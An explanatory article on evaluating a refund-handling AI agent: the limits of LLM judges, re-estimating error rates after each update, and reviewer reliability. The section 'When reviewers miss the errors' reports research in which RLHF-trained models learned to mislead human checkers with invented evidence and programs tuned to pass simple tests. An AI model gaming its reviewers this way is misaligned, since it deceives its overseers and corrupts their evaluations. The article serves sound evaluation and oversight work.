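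The refund shop is in this position. Its signal agrees with the truth in 94.25% of conversations, and the agent succeeds in 95%. Here ρ² is about 0.33, so 400 human verdicts combined with the signal are at best as informative as 600 without it. Agreement is a poor measure of a judge's value in this setting, because a judge that approved everything would agree with the truth more often than the shop's signal does, in 95% of conversations, without reducing the number of human verdicts needed.

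Dorner and colleagues measured how many labels could be saved on MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark, and on comparisons of chatbot replies. Binary verdicts saved more than half of the labels only when leading models judged the much weaker Llama-2-7B. Those models are now old, but the proof doesn't depend on them.

The limit is looser when judging is easier than doing the task. A judge that makes half as many mistakes as the agent could, at best, make each human verdict as informative as four without the judge. A judge that recalculates refunds might reach this level when checking amounts, but probably not when checking explanations. The proof also assumes that the shop picks cases uniformly at random. In the refund example, sampling flagged and unflagged conversations at different rates makes each verdict as informative as about 2.5 verdicts on randomly chosen cases.

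Without any human verdicts, a weak judge can rank versions of an agent in the wrong order. For example, if an update corrects a mistake that the agent shared with the judge, the judge will count the correct answer as an error.

### Why each update needs new verdicts

An update can change the judge's error rates, so a correction that uses the old rates can be wrong. Suppose a new version halves the failure rate from 5% to 2.5%, but its conversations are longer and the judge's false-alarm rate rises from 5% to 8%. The judge now flags 9.8% of conversations. If the shop corrects this figure with the old error rates, it estimates a failure rate of 6.4% and rejects a version that fails half as often as the old one.

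Longer runs seem harder to judge. Ameur and colleagues cite an analysis of three judges on web-browsing runs with expert labels. The judges marked 12% to 16% of the successful runs as failures in the shortest third of runs, and 52% to 82% in the longest third. Ameur and colleagues did not rerun this analysis, and they caution that length may not be the only cause. In their own simulation with four agents, correcting every agent's success rate with the same error rates biased the results by up to 24.5 points and never produced the right ranking in 250 attempts. Random human audits kept the bias below 0.3 points.

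*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that such a correction can reverse a comparison. On a set of biology questions, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B. The judge, Mistral Large, had a J of 0.09 on Gemma's answers and 0.38 on Qwen's. When Fiedler corrected both models' scores with shared error rates, Gemma appeared to be 33 points worse, and the 95% interval excluded zero. With separate human labels for each model, the weighted prediction-powered method correctly put Gemma ahead, but by 15 points instead of 4.8.

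Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model and an interval for the difference. A clear difference is a reason not to share error rates between models, but failing to find one doesn't prove that sharing is safe. On mathematics questions, the interval included zero and the models were almost equally accurate, yet correcting with shared error rates put Gemma 8.9 points behind.

The refund shop therefore needs a new random sample for each version it seriously considers releasing. A confidence sequence also has to start again, because its guarantee covers only one unchanged agent. If only the judge changes, the shop can run the new judge on conversations that employees have already reviewed and calculate its error rates without new human work.

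### When reviewers miss the errors

Employees make mistakes too, and an agent can learn to produce errors that people overlook. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this with two 7-billion-parameter models. They trained one to answer questions about long passages and argue for its answers, using reward models built from human judgements. They trained the other to write programs and rewarded it for passing the two simplest tests of each program, because people who checked programs mostly wrote a few simple tests.

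They then asked people to judge outputs from before and after training, without revealing which was which. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes per question, and ten students with programming experience had ten minutes per program.

| Task and reward | Rise in human approval | Missed failures before training | Missed failures after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model for this task | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
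| Questions, general reward model | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models' real accuracy barely changed. The reviewers tried just as hard after the models were trained, spending slightly longer on the programs and writing slightly more tests. But the trained models' wrong answers came with more consistent arguments and more convincing invented evidence. Their wrong programs were harder to read and often passed every test the reviewers wrote. When Wen and colleagues trained models on actual correctness instead, the wrong outputs misled people far less often.

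Wen and colleagues warn that developers who spot-check a few examples can be misled in the same way. Their study used small models and strict time limits, so the percentages don't apply to an employee who can look up an order. A refund amount is also easier to check than a claim about a long passage. The risk is greater for explanations, which can sound fair but misstate the policy.

More recent work suggests that people have particular trouble locating errors in long runs. For *LongRCA Bench*, 22 computer science students annotated failed runs that averaged 156 steps. When Zhang and colleagues compared pairs of annotations for the same run, only 40.3% of the pairs agreed on the step where the failure began, and in 38.1% the chosen steps were more than 20 apart. Two experts reviewed the disagreements, and the final check removed 60 of 1,200 runs, partly because of unresolved ambiguity. *TRAJDEBUG*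 (2026) reports only moderate agreement among three annotators on which steps were wrong, with a kappa of 0.538. A spot check is therefore more reliable if the reviewer judges only whether the refund, explanation and handover were right, and the cause is investigated separately.

The shop can test its reviewers the same way it would test a model judge, by adding a few conversations with planted errors to the sample. It can also have a more experienced employee review some conversations without a time limit. Above all, it should keep the spot-check verdicts out of training, or the employees' approval becomes another proxy.

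### When something seems off

Reviewers sometimes feel that a new version is worse but can't say why, as OpenAI's testers did before the GPT-4o update in April 2025. An experienced reviewer's unease is a good reason to delay a release and look more closely. *TRAJDEBUG* sensibly used a stricter rule for creating labels, and did not let annotators mark a step as wrong for vague reasons such as "the agent seems off-track."

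The shop can test the impression with a blind comparison. It gives both versions the same 20 requests, shuffles the replies and asks other employees which reply in each pair is worse. If they pick the new version at least 15 times, chance is an unlikely explanation, since it would produce that result about 2% of the time. The test only covers problems that show in a single reply, so finding one that builds up over a long conversation requires comparing whole conversations.

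Meanwhile, the reviewer can point to the replies that prompted the feeling. *AutoLibra* (Zhu, Cuvin and colleagues, 2026) turns such remarks into measurable criteria. A language model splits each remark into separate points and links each point to what the agent did. It then groups similar points and writes a definition for each group, with examples of good and bad behaviour. A judge can use the definitions to grade other runs. People took less than five minutes per run to give the original remarks.

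The best sets of criteria captured 60% of the points people made about simulated social conversations and 88% of those about web tasks. Most of the feedback came from the researchers, so customers or employees might raise points that are harder to capture. A complaint that the agent "sounds impatient" might become a criterion against short replies, which the agent could satisfy by writing longer ones. The reviewer who made the complaint should therefore read the next version without seeing its score on the new criterion.
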